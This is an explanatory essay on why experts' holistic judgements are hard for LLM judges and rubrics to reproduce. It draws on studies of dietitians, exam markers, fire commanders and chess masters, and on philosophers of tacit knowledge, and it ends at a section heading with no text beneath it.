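# Why expert judgement in specialised fields is hard to score automatically

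## What expert evaluation and automated scoring are

In expert evaluation, trained practitioners judge the quality of work in their own field. Dietitians review dietary advice, examiners mark essays, and engineers check one another's designs. Automated scoring uses software instead, mostly to save money, because highly trained people take a long time to score open-ended answers. The software is now often a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In specialised fields, the software's scores often differ from those of experts.

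A 35-year-old man who weighs 230 pounds goes to the gym every day, wants to lose weight and gain muscle, and asks which diets he should consider. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) had registered dietitians, people who had once consulted a dietitian, and several language models each write criteria for a good answer to this question. A chatbot might propose a moderate daily calorie deficit, list foods high in protein and low in sugar, and add that some people do well eating only between noon and eight in the evening, though this does not suit everyone.

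A dietitian might reject the reply, reasoning that a man who already trains every day will seize on the fasting and forget the rest. This is a holistic judgement, which means one overall verdict on a piece of work that is not computed from separate scores. The dietitian can give reasons for the verdict but did not use a rule to combine them.

A second way to judge the reply is with a rubric, a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights or descriptions of levels. The scorer marks each criterion as met or not met, or gives it a level. Dietitians in the study wrote criteria that specified an acceptable calorie deficit, and one of them ruled out specific diets such as ketogenic eating or intermittent fasting. A lay participant wanted examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods. Suppose the reply earns 6 points for the deficit and 4 for the foods, but loses 5 for including a specific diet.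 A human scorer using this rubric gives it 5 out of 10.

An LLM judge, a large language model asked to score or compare pieces of work, then applies the same rubric. It awards the 6 points and the 4. On the last criterion it treats the remark about fasting as a passing mention, so it deducts nothing and gives the reply 10 out of 10. The same reply has now received a rejection, half marks and full marks. The weights and verdicts are invented, but the wording of the dietitian's criterion does allow both readings.

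### Holistic and analytic scoring

In analytic scoring, the examiner scores each criterion separately and a rule combines the scores. *Constructed-Response Test Questions* (Livingston, 2009), a short guide from the testing organisation ETS, gives an example from applied mathematics in which a response earns one point for identifying the relevant variables, one for writing an equation that will solve the problem, and one for solving it correctly. In holistic scoring, the examiner reads the whole response and assigns a single number.

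Holistic examiners usually have a rubric too, which describes a typical response at each score level. To apply it, they also need exemplars, which are real responses chosen to represent a score such as 4 or 5, and borderline cases that barely earned the higher score or narrowly missed it.

Two scorers are more likely to give a response the same score if they score it analytically. But Livingston sets two conditions for this method. The question's designer must be able to specify the features that earn or lose points, and the features must be separable, so that quality does not depend on how they interact. The imagined dietitian's objection fails the second condition. How much the remark about fasting should lower the score depends on who is reading and what else the reply contains, and a fixed penalty of 5 cannot reflect that. Livingston holds that no list of features, each present or absent,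 can describe quality in tests of writing ability, and examiners score such work holistically.

The rule that combines the criteria matters as much as the criteria do. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scheme of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models handle health conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria, and each criterion $j$ carries a weight $w_j$ between −10 and 10, never zero. A model decides whether the response fits the criterion, which makes $z_j$ equal to 1, or does not, which makes it 0. The score is the points earned over the points available:

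$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

The human scorer's marks give the diet reply a score of (6 + 4 − 5)/10, or 50%. Penalties can push a score below zero. But because the rule only adds up marks, good features can offset bad ones, and a reply with one dangerous sentence may still score well if it has enough sound ones. A dietitian who judges the reply as a whole could decide that the dangerous sentence outweighs the rest.

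### How an LLM judge works

Developers ask an LLM judge for one of three kinds of judgement. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes two of them. In direct assessment, the model scores a single response, and in pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two responses to the same instruction. In the third kind, which uses a rubric, the model decides only whether a response meets one criterion.

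The choice between comparing two answers and scoring one depends on what the verdict is for. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which concerns judges that mark students' mathematics, links pairwise comparison to collecting preferences for training models, and single scores to grading and educational feedback. A student needs to know how good a solution is, not just whether it is better than someone else's.

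Grading each criterion as met or not met suits very large jobs. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows for medical searches against 41,180 criteria from physicians' rubrics, with a separate request to the judge for each criterion. The median summary had 12 criteria, and about three in ten of all criteria described content to avoid. Separate requests stop the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next, but they also mean that the judge never returns a verdict on the summary as a whole.

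The judge's instructions come in a prompt, which usually contains a role, the original question, the work to be judged, some statement of the standard, and the required format for the reply. The statement of the standard can be very brief. One prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the model the role of expert evaluator, lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness with a line on each, and requires a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. The pairwise version allows A, B or a tie, with a confidence rating. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses a fuller prompt that includes a rubric, and the model must write feedback based strictly on that rubric before it gives a score from 0 to 4.

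Some prompts give the model a persona. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's choices with those of dietitians and clinical psychologists, both with and without a line telling the model that it belonged to the profession. The prompt also included the client's question, two candidate answers in random order, and a specific question about the answers, such as which was more accurate. The model could return only the label of the better answer.

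Such prompts contain little that is specific to any one profession. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) finds studies that judge medical systems on communication, presentation, relevance and safety. In one of them, a 1–5 safety scale covers disclaimers, the avoidance of harmful advice and referral to professionals where appropriate. The judge has to decide what "harmful" means. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) point out that the word is ambiguous, since harm may be physical, emotional or reputational, and that each of these senses is itself vague at the edges. They worry that a model settles on one reading where several are legitimate, and that people then take the result as final. Human scorers also settle on readings, but a panel of them can argue about which to use, while one model applied to forty thousand criteria brings the same habits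 of interpretation to all of them.

### Measuring agreement

The usual test of an automated judge is how often it matches an expert. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which the two give the same verdict. It misleads badly when most items pass. Suppose an expert and a judge each mark 100 replies as pass or fail:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
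| Expert: pass | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| Expert: fail | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 78 + 2 replies, or 80%, but the judge caught only 2 of the 12 replies that the expert failed. A program that passed every reply would have higher agreement with the expert, at 88%.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If the judge handed out its 88 passes at random, both would pass a reply 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of the time and both would fail it 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4% of the time, so chance alone gives about 78.9%. With $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for chance agreement,

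$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.800 - 0.789}{1 - 0.789} \approx 0.05$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level, so this judge is barely better than passing the same number of replies at random. The program that passes every reply gets exactly 0. If the expert and the judge had each passed half of the replies, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

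When failures are rare, a handful of cases can change kappa a lot. If the judge had caught 5 of the 12 bad replies and its totals had stayed the same, kappa would rise to 0.34. The table itself is therefore worth checking wherever a study prints one.

For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. *IndoNutriQA* (Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI answers to clinical nutrition questions in Indonesian, used two small, older language models to score the same answers from 1 to 5. The two judges were within a point of each other 84.6% of the time on completeness, with a weighted kappa of 0.711, and 80.7% of the time on safety, with a weighted kappa of only 0.251. Safety scores were crowded near the top of the scale, where two judges can hardly avoid giving similar scores.

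### Two senses of resisting automation

When people call expert judgement hard to automate, they may mean simply that the machine disagrees with the experts. Fatyanosa and colleagues found a case of this when a dietitian and two nutritionists rescored 50 of the answers. The experts' consensus score for safety averaged 3.78 out of 5, while one of the model judges averaged 4.92. (The three experts were also far apart from one another on safety, so it is not obvious what the judge should have matched.)

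The other meaning is that the machine agrees with the experts for the wrong reasons, so even high agreement is not reassuring. ETS's essay scorer, e-rater, is an old and clear example. Its operators give it essays that expert examiners have scored, and it uses linguistic features of the writing to predict the score an expert would assign. Livingston says plainly that it cannot read or understand an essay, and he reports that it agrees with human scorers as closely as they agree with each other. If agreement were the only test, software would have mastered this kind of essay marking by 2009.

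E-rater measures proxies, which are features that tend to accompany quality but are not quality itself. A proxy works only as long as it keeps accompanying quality. Suppose good dietary replies usually end by referring the reader to a dietitian. An automated judge that only checked for that sentence would match the experts fairly often, but it would also reward bad advice with the sentence pasted at the end. Testing it on more ordinary replies would not expose the fault, because in those replies the sentence still usually accompanies good advice.

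### Three explanations and the questions that divide them

Three explanations of the difficulty compete:

- Experts rely on tacit knowledge, which they use but cannot fully put into words, so every rubric leaves out part of their standard.
- An expert's verdict is a simple weighting of a few cues (observable features of the case) plus noise, meaning unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, so much of what looks like depth is inconsistency.
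- A model can learn an expert standard that nobody has stated, through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, here on work that experts have scored.

Some of these accounts can be held together. Someone could believe, for example, that experts have tacit knowledge and that a model can learn it from examples. But the accounts lead to different expectations on four questions. One is whether experts agree with each other. The noise account predicts wide disagreement between equally qualified people, which would leave a machine with no stable standard to match. Another is how much of the standard experts can write down, given time and help, which directly tests the claim about tacit knowledge.

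Another question is whether model judges lack knowledge of the field, better instructions or examples of scored work. Whichever remedy closes the gap with experts is evidence about its cause. If a more careful rubric is enough, little of the standard was tacit, but if only scored examples help, the case for learning from them gets stronger. The last question is whether a judge that matches experts' scores is judging the same thing they are. This matters most for learning from examples, since a model trained to reproduce scores can succeed, as e-rater did, by finding features that merely correlate with them.

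## How expert evaluators reach a verdict

The three explanations differ on what an expert's judgement is worth and whether software can learn it, but they are largely consistent on how experts judge. An expert recognises a familiar kind of work, reasons through whatever needs checking, and knows from practice what happens when somebody relies on such work. The dietitian who rejected the diet reply might, within a minute, have recognised a stock weight-loss answer, checked the size of the calorie deficit, and remembered clients who took up fasting and then trained on an empty stomach.

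### Recognising a familiar pattern

The best-known evidence on recognition comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider no more moves than weaker players do, but the moves they consider are better. He also found that masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after looking at it for five seconds.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, and then set up as much of it as possible on an empty board. On the first attempt the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces from real positions at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did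 worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's better memory was evidently limited to arrangements that occur in chess.

Players cannot describe what they take in during those five seconds, so Chase and Simon timed the gaps between pieces as players put them down. Pieces placed within two seconds of each other were usually related on the board, for example because one defended the other. Pieces separated by longer pauses were related about as often as they would be by chance. Chase and Simon concluded that each quick burst was a "chunk", a group of pieces that the player remembers as a single unit. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three very common types, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king.

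Chase and Simon expected the master to recall bigger chunks than the beginner but no more of them, on the assumption that everyone's short-term memory holds the same number. Instead, the master averaged 7.7 chunks per position and the beginner 5.3. They suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger structures, or might fill gaps from general knowledge of where pieces tend to stand. Their study had only three players, but the results of a later replication, *Expert Chess Memory*, correlated highly with theirs, and the masters in it used even larger chunks. The master's advantage seemed to disappear on random boards, but later experiments have usually found that strong players keep a small advantage there.

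Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) studied something closer to judgement than remembering a position. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, they interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. At 127 of these, the commander had recognised the situation as familiar and had known what to do. Commanders had compared two or more options at fewer than one in eight of the points. According to an account from the USDA Forest Service, the commanders told the researchers that they never made decisions. Each had quickly thought of one option, checked that it would work, and gone ahead. Psychologists call this a recognition-primed decision.

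The count depends partly on how the researchers defined a decision. When a commander could not think of any alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might have tried, or suggested one themselves. Still, the commanders' difficulty in naming alternatives suggests that they had not been weighing any.

A firefighter once led a crew into a burning house and turned a hose on what looked like the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was becoming very hot and oddly quiet. The firefighter had no idea what was happening but ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the real fire was in the basement. The firefighter credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues infer that the cues did not fit the usual pattern, in which heat, noise and the effect of water go together. Evaluators of written work may be in a similar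 position when they feel that an answer is wrong before they can say where.

Experts can recognise only situations like those they have met before, and their recognition is reliable only if they learned the right lessons from that experience. One fire in the study, at an oil pumping station, lasted almost a week and was unlike anything the local crews had fought. The crews deliberated between options at 8 of 22 decision points, compared with 10 of 134 across all the other incidents. They also had more time and made many of the decisions as a group, which would have encouraged them to compare options even in a familiar fire.

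### Recognition and reasoning in examination marking

Judging finished work usually leaves more time for reasoning than a fire does. Suto and Greatorex (2006), in *A cognitive psychological exploration of the GCSE marking process*, examined how markers combine it with recognition. GCSEs are the examinations that most pupils in England take at 16. Six experienced examiners in mathematics and six in business studies each marked up to five pupils' papers while saying their thoughts aloud. Apart from confirming that a pupil had left a space blank, the examiners used four strategies:

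- Matching: the examiner compares a letter, number or word in a fixed place with the answer in the mark scheme, the examiners' name for a rubric.
- Scanning: the examiner searches the whole answer space for a particular detail. One business studies examiner gave two marks on catching sight of the right name and job title.
- Evaluating: the examiner reads for meaning and judges whether the answer is sound, using the mark scheme but also knowledge of the subject, teaching experience and a sense of what pupils typically write.
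- Scrutinising: the answer is unexpected, and the examiner tries to reconstruct the pupil's reasoning to decide whether it is a valid alternative or where it went wrong.

Matching relies almost entirely on recognition, while evaluating and scrutinising also involve slow, deliberate reasoning. In one case of scrutinising, a pupil named a company's finance director as a decision-maker, which the examiner thought unusual. The examiner checked who the person was, reasoned that a finance director can sometimes have a decisive influence, looked for a supporting reason in the answer, found one, and gave two marks.

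The choice of strategy depends mostly on the question. In *What goes through a marker's mind*, Greatorex and Suto (2005) reported that examiners differed somewhat in the strategies they used, but the differences between subjects and questions were larger. Most questions required a combination of strategies. Within each subject, Greatorex and Suto found no clear link between an examiner's strategies and the reliability of the marking, which suggests that some questions can be marked well in several ways.

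Examiners also differ more on questions that need the slower strategies. Suto, Greatorex and Nádas (2009), in *Thinking about making the right mark*, sorted the questions in a biology paper for 16- to 18-year-olds into five that seemed to need only matching or simple scanning and 13 that seemed to need more. Before training, experienced examiners gave exactly the same mark as the leading examiner about 93% of the time on the simple questions and about 66% of the time on the others. Some of the gap may arise because a question worth more marks gives two examiners more ways to differ.

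A program that compares strings of text could do most of the matching. Scrutinising is harder to automate because examiners do it when the mark scheme doesn't list the pupil's answer. Its writer can add more acceptable answers each year, but pupils will keep producing new ones.

Examiners read essays differently. In *Inside assessment* (2019), a journal from AQA, one of England's examination boards, Sarah Hack describes a study in which 43 participants marked psychology answers. Markers first read a longer answer carefully and formed an informal, rather subjective opinion of its quality. They then reread it more lightly, judged it formally against the mark scheme, and decided on a mark. Often they read it once more to reassure themselves.

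Markers were more likely to change their minds about the longer answers than about the short ones, so the check was more than a search for reasons to keep their first impression. Markers still disagreed after checking, though. For the short-answer question, 98% of marks fell within the permitted distance of the principal examiner's mark, compared with only 72% for a 12-mark discussion question.

With practice, examiners replace some of their reasoning with recognition. Senior examiners told AQA that they absorb the mark scheme over the marking period and get faster, and that they have a gut feeling about the quality of an answer. Examiners who spoke to Suto and Greatorex described the same shift, and several worried that some colleagues stop reasoning about a question before they know it well enough. A marker who has absorbed the standard and one who has stopped checking look alike to an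 observer, because both are quick and confident.

### Knowing what the work will do

An engineer reviewing a colleague's code may reject it even though it passes every test, because the next person to change it will almost certainly break it. Experts learn to predict such consequences by seeing what followed from similar work.

A chemical plant fire that Klein and colleagues describe shows how such knowledge mixes facts with perception. Foam is the best way to put out a chemical fire, but water is better for cooling nearby storage tanks that might explode, and water dilutes foam if a crew uses both at once. The commander therefore cooled the tanks with water before switching to foam, and decided when to switch by watching the steam and heat waves coming off the tanks. A manual could include the facts about foam and water and the order in which to use them, but it would be much harder to convey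 in a manual what the steam and heat waves should look like.

Govaerts, Van de Wiel and colleagues (2012), in *Workplace-based assessment*, studied how evaluators use this kind of knowledge. Their raters were 34 Dutch general practitioners who supervised and assessed trainee doctors. Eighteen had supervised for at least seven years, averaging 13.4, and the other 16 averaged 2.6 years. Each watched two videos of a final-year medical student seeing a patient. In one, a six-minute consultation about eczema, the student communicated badly. In the other, an 18-minute consultation about angina, a heart condition, the student's performance was more mixed. Raters stopped the video when they felt able to judge, explained their verdict aloud and gave an overall rating. They then watched the rest and rated the student again.

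The researchers drew up a list of 17 dimensions of performance from the transcripts, counting both broad headings and their subdivisions. The broad headings were thinking and acting like a general practitioner, the relationship with the patient, the medical content, and the structure and timing of the consultation. Raters rarely judged these separately. One thought the student's physical examination was technically adequate but objected that it took place in complete silence, which missed a chance to win the patient's trust. Another thought the prescriptions were correct but saw no connection with the patient's feelings, and so doubted that the student could think like a general practitioner. The checklists common in clinical examinations would list technique and communication separately, but these raters judged the physical examination partly by what it communicated. Livingston requires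 features to be separable for analytic scoring, and the features these raters judged were not.

Raters also drew early conclusions about the student as a person. In the eczema case, all 28 raters whose first judgements the researchers analysed had already inferred something about the student's knowledge, character, habits or intentions. In the angina case, 78% of the experienced raters and 94% of the less experienced had done so by their first judgement. Raters sometimes disagreed in these inferences, as when one was sure that the angina student's knowledge was adequate and another called it inadequate.

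Experience made a difference to how closely raters tied their remarks to the particular case. The percentages below are the shares of raters who made each kind of remark about the angina consultation:

| Kind of remark | First judgement: experienced | First judgement: less experienced | Final judgement: experienced | Final judgement: less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out a cue in the patient's problem, behaviour or setting | 67% | 38% | 72% | 56% |
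| Judges the student's behaviour in the light of such a cue | 44% | 13% | 56% | 38% |
| Describes the effect of the student's behaviour on the patient | 44% | 0% | 50% | 31% |
| Any of these | 78% | 38% | 78% | 69% |

The third row comes closest to practical expertise. At the first judgement, eight of the 18 experienced raters described how the student's behaviour affected the patient, while none of the 16 less experienced raters did. By the end, some of the less experienced raters did too, but such case-specific remarks made up a median of 7% of their statements, against 21% for the experienced raters. The experienced group had also been general practitioners for about twice as long, so the difference may come from treating patients as much as from assessing trainees.

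Although all the raters had been trained in assessment, they differed in what they commented on, and Govaerts and colleagues found no consistent relation between these differences and experience. Nearly all the raters commented on the relationship with the patient, but at the end of the eczema case only about half of each group mentioned empathy, and most other dimensions divided the raters similarly. The study did not measure accuracy, so it does not establish that the experienced raters' closer attention to the patient led to better verdicts.

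### Learning to apply a written standard

Newcomers can quickly learn some of what experienced evaluators know. Suto and colleagues compared expert examiners in GCSE mathematics and physics with graduates who had a degree in the subject but had never taught or marked it. On the more complex physics questions, the graduates at first gave exactly the leading examiner's mark 67% of the time and the experts 76%. Everyone then attended one meeting of five or six hours, where the leading examiner went through each question and the difficulties that had come up in practice marking. Afterwards the graduates gave the same mark as the leading examiner 77% of the time and the experts 79%. In mathematics the graduates' rate rose from 79% to 87%, level with the experts. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so practice alone may account for part of the gain.

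The graduates had the mark scheme from the start, and the meeting added discussion of how to apply it to real answers. In *Teaching raters to see*, Setnik, Park and colleagues (2026) base a theory of rater training on the need for this step. They regard rating as a perceptual skill in which a rater has to recognise the relevant behaviour, interpret it in the rubric's terms, and only then choose a rating. A rubric records what experts look for, but a rater who has not learned to spot it in a real performance cannot use the rubric well.

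They recommend training in stages. Raters start with short, clear examples of good and poor performance and compare each of their ratings with an expert's straight away. They then move on to recordings of real performances, in which behaviours are harder to tell apart. Finally, they discuss their disagreements with one another and with an expert. Throughout, they practise separating what they saw from what they concluded. One rater in the Dutch study called a student cold-hearted. A trained rater would first have noted what the student did, for example not looking at the patient or not explaining the examination.

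Setnik and colleagues piloted the approach on a rubric for a conversational technique that instructors use to review simulated emergencies with medical staff. They report that raters found the training easy to use, that it took much less of the experts' time, and that the reliability of the ratings was promising, but the pilot was small. They expect training to make novices' ratings stable but some differences between experts to remain. This fits the Dutch supervisors, who attended to different things despite being trained.

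### What thinking aloud can reveal

Except for the chess experiments, most of this evidence depends on experts' own accounts of their thinking, and psychologists have long disputed how far to believe such accounts. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many experiments and concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one experiment, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so shifted towards the view in the essay. When they were asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and were unaware of any change.

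Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked to explain a response work out what would plausibly have caused it. The explanation is correct when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. An examiner who takes off a mark for a factual error will therefore probably explain the deduction correctly. But if tidy handwriting raised the mark, the examiner will probably attribute the higher mark to the clarity of the argument.

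The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (the Simon of the chess experiments) defended some verbal reports against this criticism. They argued that people give usable evidence of their thoughts when they voice them as they occur, without trying to explain them, but may well make up reasons when they explain a decision afterwards. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute as typical of how polarised psychologists had become over introspection. For the studies of evaluators, though, the two positions are compatible, because Nisbett and Wilson were mainly concerned with why people respond as they do, and Ericsson and Simon with what people are attending to.

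By that standard, the examiners who spoke while marking provide better evidence, at least for evaluating and scrutinising, which are slow enough to put into words. The Dutch supervisors provide weaker evidence because they stopped the video and then explained their verdict. Govaerts and colleagues accept that this may have pushed the supervisors to justify themselves, but point out that supervisors have to justify their ratings to trainees anyway. Omissions are also hard to interpret, since the 16 less experienced raters may have noticed the effect on the patient but not thought it worth mentioning.

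The fire commanders were describing events from memory, and 11 of the 32 incidents had happened more than three years earlier. Klein and colleagues regard introspection as a source of hypotheses, not as a direct view of thought. As a precaution, the interviewers first looked for signs that the commander had compared options and accepted another description only when they found none, so their questions were biased against the result they obtained.

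When delegates at a conference challenged the think-aloud method, Greatorex and Suto replied that senior examiners had readily recognised the four strategies as their own. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, this is weak support for the method, because examiners would recognise any plausible description of marking as their own, whether or not it was accurate.

Researchers can get round the difficulty by recording what evaluators do, as Chase and Simon did with their timings. In another study that AQA describes, researchers tracked the eye movements of five examiners while they marked the same long answer at the start of the marking period and again three weeks later. One aim was to see how far examiners still rely on the written mark scheme once they know it well. An examiner who no longer looks at the scheme can still explain a mark in its terms, so a transcript of that explanation would not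 show the change.

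## The view that experts know more than they can write down

The main arguments that experts rely on tacit knowledge predate automated scoring and come from philosophers writing about science, chess and the nature of rules. Some concern what experts can put into words, and others concern how much words can help someone who lacks the skill.

### Polanyi on tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, gave tacit knowledge its name. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, starts from perception. People who recognise a face attend to the face as a whole, although they could not recognise it without some awareness of the eyes, nose and mouth. Polanyi calls their awareness of the whole "focal" and their awareness of the features "subsidiary". His argument runs roughly as follows:

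1. To recognise a whole, a person attends to the whole and relies on a subsidiary awareness of its parts.
2. People can report what they attend to, but they may be unable to identify things of which they have only subsidiary awareness.
3. Attending to the parts instead does not solve the problem, because the parts then lose their connection with the whole. Pianists who concentrate on their fingers can find themselves unable to play.
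4. So people know things that they cannot tell.

Polanyi applies this to professional training. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and biology students learn to identify specimens in practical classes. He holds that neither words nor pictures can convey what they learn, and that each student has to discover it. Elsewhere he calls this trained recognition connoisseurship. According to the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, this is why he thought apprenticeship to a master was much more effective than instruction for passing on a skill. The economist David Autor later called the obstacle that such knowledge creates for automation "Polanyi's paradox".

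Two of Polanyi's own examples support less than he wanted. Cyclists who begin to fall steer towards the side on which they are falling, along a curve of radius

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}$$

where $v$ is their speed and $\alpha$ the angle of imbalance. Polanyi is right that memorising this would not help anyone to ride. But the formula can be written down, and an engineer could use it to build a machine that balances. His other example is an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who gave people electric shocks after certain nonsense syllables. The people soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables, but could not say which ones they were. The experimenters could, of course, because they had chosen them. An expert's inability to name a cue does not prevent somebody else from finding it.

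### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had a different target. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacks the doctrine that people act intelligently only when they first consider some truth or rule about what to do and then act on it. He calls its defenders intellectualists and argues that their doctrine leads to an infinite regress:

1. Considering a rule is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly.
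2. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of considering a rule, that earlier act would require another before it, and so on without end.
3. Nobody can complete an endless series, yet people do act intelligently.
4. So some intelligent acts do not depend on first considering a rule.

Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and still plays badly, because he does not notice when a maxim applies, or notices and applies it clumsily. Another maxim about when to use the first would not help, because he could fail to apply it in the same ways. Ryle concludes that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that certain things are true.

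Ryle still sees a use for rules, mainly in teaching. He calls them "banisters for toddlers", and says people extract them from the practice of those who are already skilled. One of his examples of a skilled person is "a good examiner". On his account, a mark scheme describes part of what good examiners do, but reading it cannot make someone a good examiner.

Ryle writes that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. Near the end of the lecture, he also writes that experts in fields such as literary style can only show what they know, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. His regress argument is about what a reader can do with a description, however complete. An LLM judge with an excellent rubric could be in the same position as the chess pupil, but we could only find out by testing its marking.

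### Why a rule cannot settle its own application

Immanuel Kant had used a similar regress in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He was concerned with how people decide whether a case falls under a rule:

1. A rule is general, so whoever uses it has to decide whether it covers the particular case.
2. If a further rule guided that decision, the user would have to decide how the further rule applied.
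3. This series must stop somewhere, or nobody could ever apply a rule.
4. So people eventually apply some rule without another rule to guide them.

Kant called the ability to apply rules to particular cases judgement, and thought that people could exercise it but not learn it from instruction. He remarked that a physician may know many excellent rules of medicine and still blunder in applying them. Hertzberg (2023) makes the same point in *Acting Automatically* with the example of an instruction manual, which is useful only to people who already know what a screwdriver is and how to use one.

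Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that people can make any action fit a rule under some interpretation, so further interpretation cannot settle what the rule requires. He held that people can follow rules because others have trained them to respond to signs in particular ways.

The diet reply mentions fasting only in passing, so scorers may be unsure whether it counts as including a specific diet. The rubric's writer might add that a mention counts if the client could act on it. Scorers would then have to decide whether this client could act on a sentence that also says fasting does not suit everyone. The added rule may well settle many other replies, so the argument is no reason to stop improving rubrics. But scorers will still have to apply the last clarification without help, however many the writer adds.

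These premises don't require the one who applies the rule to be human. A pocket calculator does not consult a rule about how to use the rules of addition, because its circuits simply respond to the keys. If training stops the regress in people, it might also do so in a language model, though the two kinds of training differ greatly. The philosopher Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, doubts that a mechanised process of this sort would be thinking. Following Ryle, she holds that thinking is something people do, carefully or carelessly, rather than something that merely happens in them. If she is right, it may be a mistake to call a model's output a judgement, but the output could still match an expert's.

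### Rules as equipment for beginners

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, turned a similar idea into a theory of how people acquire skills. *From Socrates to Expert Systems* describes five stages, with driving as one example. A novice changes gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner has learned from examples what a straining engine sounds like, and changes gear by the sound. At the third stage, competence, drivers notice more than they can handle, so they choose a goal, such as arriving quickly, and focus on what is relevant to it. A proficient driver senses on a wet bend that the car is going too fast but still has to decide whether to brake, while an expert slows down without having to decide.

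Dreyfus and Dreyfus conclude that "the expert is simply not following any rules". They use this to explain a problem Edward Feigenbaum had when building expert systems, programs that apply rules elicited from specialists. When Feigenbaum suggested a rule to specialists, they would agree, then add that anyone who saw enough cases would find it was not true. He complained that knowledge was in danger of becoming "ten thousand special cases". Dreyfus and Dreyfus reply that expert knowledge is exactly that, and that experts pressed for rules fall back on the ones they learned as students.

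As evidence, they report that Stuart Dreyfus had an international chess master, Julio Kaplan, add up numbers read aloud at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, apparently without any attention to spare for analysis. The test had only one player, and it shows only that he did not need conscious reasoning. Experts could still be following rules without realising it, if Nisbett and Wilson are right about how little people know of their own mental processes. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, find that implausible but admit that nobody can prove it false.

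The theory also fits driving better than marking. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accept that experts reason much as beginners do when a situation is unfamiliar. Examiners often meet unfamiliar answers, and the GCSE examiners who scrutinised such answers reasoned slowly despite years of experience.

### Sadler on preset criteria

University teachers commonly give students a list of grading criteria in advance. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that such lists cannot do what teachers want. Many qualities can make an essay better or worse, and the list includes only some of them. Criteria that look separate on the list also overlap when a marker applies them. If the list contains both coherence and logical structure, an essay with its points in a confusing order may lose marks twice for one fault.

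Sadler's central case is a marker who finds a piece of work brilliant as a whole but cannot rate it as outstanding on the separate criteria. Suppose a marker scores an essay out of 5 on each of four criteria, giving it 3 for argument, 4 for use of sources, 3 for structure and 4 for expression, a total of 14 out of 20. The marker still thinks it is the best in the class because it exposes a mistaken assumption in the question, and none of the four criteria gives credit for that.

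The marker could report 14, a grade that seems wrong, or raise the separate scores until they add up to 18, which would make them false. The marker could also add a criterion for originality, but the students did not know about it when they wrote, and every other essay would need a score on it too. A second essay has earned 4 on every criterion, for a total of 16, so the rubric ranks it above the brilliant one, even though the marker finds it competent but empty. These essays and scores are invented, but Sadler describes both kinds of mismatch and holds that the marker's overall verdict may be the sound one.

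Sadler is right that the total may be wrong, but a mismatch between the total and a marker's overall judgement does not show which is at fault. A marker overly impressed by a fluent opening paragraph would feel just as sure of that judgement. Sadler's case is more convincing if several markers, reading independently, would all move the total in the same direction for similar reasons. They might still share a bias, but one person's careless reading could no longer explain the difference.

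### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

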